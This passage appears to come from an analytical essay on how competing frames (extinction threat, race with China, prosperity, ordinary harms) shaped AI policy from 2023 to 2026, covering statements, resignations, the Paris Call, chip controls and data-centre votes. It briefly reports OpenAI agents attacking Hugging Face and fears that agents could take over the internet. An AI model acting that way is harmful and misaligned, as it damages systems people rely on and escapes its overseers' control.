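Definitions account for the small remainder. Two thirds of the basic disagreements are therefore about causes or forecasts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects capable AI to arrive gradually, with personal AI assistants that block manipulation by other AI as a filter blocks spam. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy expects AI to modify itself, and argues that controlling it permanently would require complex software to stay free of errors for a century or more. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether safety measures can keep up with AI and whether people could recover from a failure.

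The podcast's guests mainly discussed whether a catastrophe would happen, while the economists asked how large a chance of one people should accept. This difference may explain why the podcast result seems to conflict with the finding that economists' limits on acceptable risk differ mostly because of values. Two guests who agreed that extinction would be terrible might still disagree about risking it for a much longer life. One host chose the guests, so the sample is narrow, and people don't always give their real reasons in an interview.

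Koçak and colleagues sort speakers only into optimists, pessimists and neutrals, but people who see AI as a protector, a partner or a successor also differ in the same kinds of premises.

Hinton's hope that AI will protect people depends on a forecast that people will be unable to control AI, and on a claim that training can give AI a lasting concern for people. Soares accepts the forecast but doubts that training can do this. Fei-Fei Li's objection about dignity concerns values, and would apply even if AI did protect people.

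People who see AI as a partner, as Salib and Goldstein do, need a different causal claim, that AI will gain more from trading with people than from attacking them. They also have to forecast that people will still have something to offer AI. Experiments could give some evidence of whether AI systems keep agreements they would gain by breaking. It is harder to test in advance whether human work will remain valuable.

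People who would welcome AI as a successor may agree with MIRI's forecast that machines will replace humanity. They disagree with MIRI partly about whether machines can count as humanity's descendants, which is a matter of definition, and partly about whether a good future for those machines would make up for the loss of people. Better forecasts of AI progress could not settle either question.

Words such as "mother", "partner" and "child" are powerful frames because they make disputed premises sound settled. Calling AI a "mother" implies that it already loves us, "partner" implies that it already gains from cooperating with us, and "child" implies that it will outlive us, as parents usually expect of their children.

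## How framing has entered decisions about AI

Politicians and the heads of AI companies use competing frames to explain what they want to do about AI. They also have rivals to beat, investors to satisfy and accidents to answer for, and any of these could be the real reason for a decision that follows a speech. The order of events is therefore not enough to show that a frame changed a decision.

### Four frames

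Four frames are common among people with power over AI. Each makes one kind of decision look obvious, partly because of what it leaves out.

| Frame | Decision that looks obvious | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction threat | Ban superintelligence or slow its development | People who would die waiting for the benefits, and harm AI already does |
| Race with rivals | Build faster and keep chips from rivals | The chance that the winner loses control of its own AI |
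| Engine of prosperity | Remove rules and build data centres | Who gets the gains, and losses nobody can undo |
| Ordinary technology with ordinary harms | Apply existing laws on products, work, land and pollution | A first accident too large to recover from |

Few people use only one frame. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei begins with his father, who died a few years before doctors could cure his disease. He then warns about losing control of AI, and adds that not building it could leave it to authoritarian powers. Together these points make a case for building AI slowly. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei feels obliged to open his essays with AI's great potential, which he asserts more than he argues for. The complaint is serious because the size of the benefits determines how much risk they could justify.

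### Statements from 2023 to 2025

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that the whole world should make it a priority to prevent AI from causing human extinction, as it should with dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it. The comparison with nuclear war made AI look like a matter for governments, although the statement recommended no policy.

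Governments acted within months. Britain had announced a taskforce on AI models in April 2023, partly to help the country build and adopt them. In September it renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and focused it on severe risks. In October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety information with the government. The taskforce is better evidence than the order that framing mattered, because its purpose changed after the statement. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, so officials were also reacting to a much more capable product. Internal papers could show whether they had the statement or GPT-4 in mind.

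The US vice president, JD Vance, used the prosperity and race frames at a summit in Paris in February 2025. He told other leaders that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. The speech justified American deregulation after the fact, since President Trump had revoked Biden's order three weeks earlier. Three days after the speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Governments rarely plan such a change so quickly, so it was probably under way before Vance spoke.

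In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The signers included Hinton, Bengio and Steve Wozniak. Ten years earlier, Wozniak had looked forward to people living as robots' pampered pets. More than a year after the call, companies were still trying to build superintelligence, so a warning of extinction with famous supporters was evidently not enough to bring about a prohibition.

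### The warnings of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that his post soon had more than 115 million views. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent.

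Days later, Amodei published his call to slow the improvement of AI. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian countries. The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind endorsed the call for a slower pace.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of such agents could take over the entire internet.

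Amodei's earlier writing supports this account. In January he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a warning of about 20,000 words. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) considered the essay's remedies more valuable than its warnings. Amodei argued in the essay that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. He used both the danger frame and the race frame in January and again in September but reached a different conclusion the second time, so new events explain the change better than framing does.

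OpenAI had also slowed some of its work before Coxon resigned. In August, Bilge (2026) reported in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks while it improved its security. Coxon's post may still have affected when Amodei published and how readily other executives agreed with him. Drafts of the essay from before September 8 would show how much of it he had planned by then.

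The public seems to have reacted quickly. In a poll by Blue Rose Research dated September 9, 64 percent of about 2,300 respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that a Bloomberg journalist described the results as a year's change in attitudes in one week. Franzen also notes that Blue Rose is aligned with the Democrats, and that a think tank had criticised its AI polling for leading questions. Leading questions could make the 64 percent too high, but they would not explain a sudden rise if the wording stayed the same. The poll also can't show whether people reacted to the word "extinction", to an insider resigning, or to months of news about misbehaving agents.

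### How the White House responded

Trump called concerns about AI risks a "hoax" on September 14 and efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy" (Global News, *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"*, 2026). He also said he was the only "guardrail" AI needed (The Irish Times, *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence are part of 'sick conspiracy'*, 2026).

Vance was more ambivalent. The same day, he called companies' requests for regulation "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). But he also said the administration wanted to "regulate smartly" while staying ahead of China, and that Congress and the White House should agree on the rules. He then advised developers on the All-In podcast, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." Times of Oman's *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation*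 (2026) reports that he objected to a "one-world governance structure" for AI and complained that companies could not get tools to defend themselves against Anthropic's newest models. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) reported that in October he compared the alarm over AI, and attempts to regulate it, with governments' response to Covid-19.

Taken literally, Vance's advice to stop goes further than Amodei's request to slow down. But a company that stopped alone would give up its lead to competitors, including the Chinese companies that Vance wants America to beat. Shared rules are meant to solve this problem, which Vance's answer leaves unsolved.

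People drew different conclusions from the Frankenstein comparison. Hale (2026), in *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'*, reported that American lawmakers wanted guardrails in place before the midterm elections. In their debate, the monster was a reason for government to step in, while Vance used it to tell companies to solve the problem themselves. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, interpreted Vance's half-sceptical position as preparation for the next presidential election. If Galbraith is right, Vance's position should change with voters' opinions, even without new information about AI.

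The administration's actions were also less dismissive than its language, which included the words "hoax" and "conspiracy." In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He also says that a White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended industry-wide steps similar to his own proposal for outside evaluators.

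### Whether warnings serve the companies that give them

James O'Sullivan (2025), a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that such warnings mainly help AI companies. In his view, the warnings turn questions about company accountability, lost jobs and biased algorithms into abstract puzzles. The developers then appear as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that he says requires "massive capital investment, minimal regulation and concentrated decision-making authority".

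AI companies do have something to gain from warning about AI. Saying that software could take over the internet makes it sound very capable, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei issued his warning. The idea that careful people must build dangerous AI before careless people do also gives a company a reason to keep building AI, however dangerous the company believes it to be.

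But people with no stake in these companies give the same warnings. MIRI has done so for years, and Bilge writes for ControlAI, a campaign group that asks readers to contact their lawmakers and accuses OpenAI of being unable to control its systems. Coxon's case is less clear. He left Anthropic two months before he would have received any of its shares, but he still owns OpenAI shares, so he could gain from excitement about AI in general.

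These critics are strong evidence that the warnings are more than marketing. Companies may still benefit, because even a sincere warning from an outsider can make AI look powerful and attract investors. Testing O'Sullivan's claim about effects therefore requires looking at what companies gain from the warnings, whatever the motives behind them.

"Minimal regulation" is a poor description of the record. In June 2026 Amodei called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), and The Decoder reported that Anthropic wanted binding audits. Biden's executive order, which O'Sullivan cites as an example of misplaced attention, put its strongest requirements on the developers of the largest models.

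A critic could answer that rich companies can afford audits that smaller competitors can't. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, accepts that AI needs regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Vance, despite his remark about a Trojan horse, said on the podcast that Amodei was sincere and that his position was "not about regulatory capture". Sincerity offers little protection, though, because a company can honestly believe in rules that happen to suit it. Rules that apply only above a certain size would at least spare small competitors.

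Companies' sacrifices are better evidence than their statements. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Six weeks is a real sacrifice when, by Amodei's account, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay itself and announced it less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when a reputation for care was especially valuable. O'Sullivan's claim would be much harder to defend if Anthropic supported a law that burdened it more than its competitors, at a time when that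 law might pass.

O'Sullivan also argues that these warnings draw attention away from people AI already harms. Experiments on readers have not found this effect. A more direct test would compare the hearings, staff and money that governments devote to present harms before and after prominent warnings.

People can also reject the extinction frame and still support action on AI risks. Franzen expects any AI able to destroy humanity to be intelligent enough to value humanity, which is doubtful because intelligence does not guarantee concern for people. He is much more afraid of people using AI against one another, so he still supports international cooperation on AI security.

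### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, President Macron of France hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, to agree on a declaration on advanced AI. Six countries and ten companies signed at first, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), although the US Treasury secretary joined the discussions.

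The developers promised to build ways to shut down their models, including during training, and to disclose known risks. They also agreed to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised whistleblowers safe channels for reporting dangers. Both groups committed to sharing information about serious incidents, but agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for doing so would help. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the urgent priorities, though the Canadian copy omits the word. The declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA criticized it as weak.

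The declaration combines several frames, describing AI as an unprecedented driver of progress and then warning about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This combination may have made it easier to sign. Its modest demands also made it easier, since outside testing only has to be consistent with companies' existing practices. The attack on Hugging Face, one of the signatories, had also given companies a practical reason to share warnings.

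At the Paris summit of February 2025, the United States declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. In November 2026 it declined to sign one on safety and security. The two declarations differed so much in emphasis that an objection to international commitments explains both refusals better than an objection to the wording. Wording may have mattered more to China, which signed only the first, and to Britain, which signed only the second. Drafts and negotiators' notes would show whether any government asked for changes in emphasis or only for weaker commitments.

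Two weeks after the Paris Call, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His request is not yet a decision, and its first test will be whether the United States and China, both absent from the Paris Call, take part in negotiations.

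### Chip controls and whether race framing fulfils itself

The United States introduced broad controls on selling advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT and before the extinction statement, so later talk of superintelligence cannot have caused them, although it may have helped to justify their expansion. Since November 19, 2026, companies also need licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The controls reduce American chipmakers' sales, so those companies' interests do not explain them, but American AI developers gain from weaker Chinese competitors.

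Rivalry with China is real, but describing AI as a race could make it more intense. Suppose each country can either slow down or race. Both slowing down is worth 4 to each country, and both racing is worth 2. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If p is the probability that the other country slows down, slowing down is better when

4p > 3p + 2(1 − p)

which means that p has to be above two thirds. If talk of a race lowers each government's confidence in the other from 70 to 60 percent, both will race. Each will then see the other racing and conclude that it was right.

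If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better whatever the other country did, and talk of a race would change nothing. Race framing can therefore be self-fulfilling only if both countries would rather slow down together than win alone. Leaders will value winning highly if they believe the first superintelligence will bring lasting dominance, but they have much less reason to race if they think the winner would lose control of it. Warnings about takeover could therefore make cooperation easier if both governments believed them.

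There is some evidence that race framing affects decisions inside companies. Coxon described "excessive paranoia of China" that can help justify pushing ahead, though he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors. In his November essay, Amodei rejects a pause partly to keep authoritarian states from building AI first. He still wants talks with China and a slower pace, so believing in a race does not rule out slowing down.

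Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes an agreement with China to limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each country can build. Large power supplies are easier to observe than software, so each side could be more confident that the other was complying. More efficient chips and algorithms would weaken the limit over time.

Chip controls may delay Chinese developers and give American companies time to work on safety, which is why Amodei supports them. But they may also convince China that it is in a race and must make its own chips. To show that framing has an effect beyond that of the controls, researchers would have to find that Chinese spending or secrecy increased after American speeches about winning, when neither the controls nor American models had changed. The incident hotline shows that framing AI as a race has not prevented all cooperation, but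 sharing news of accidents requires much less trust than agreeing to slow down.

### Local votes on data centres

On November 3, 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry in nearly every one, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

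These concerns belong to the ordinary-harms frame. They are largely local, so residents could vote against a data centre without any opinion about superintelligence. A general dislike of AI may still have added votes. For example, someone who fears losing their job to AI might find it easier to object to a data centre's effect on water bills.

Researchers could test whether opposition to data centres comes from opinions of AI or from local effects by comparing these results with votes on warehouses or factories that use as much land, water and electricity. If voters rejected data centres much more often, their opinions of AI would be a likely reason. If opposition fell sharply with distance from the site, that would suggest local effects mattered most. In an experiment, researchers could also describe the same proposed building as an "AI data centre" to half of the respondents and as a "data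 centre" to the rest.

Voters who care only about their bills could still slow AI down by blocking data centers, because developers need more computing power to train and run larger models. A local restriction can stop a particular data center, which the Paris Call cannot do. But a company that loses a vote in one town can build in another, so the effect on AI depends on how many places refuse.
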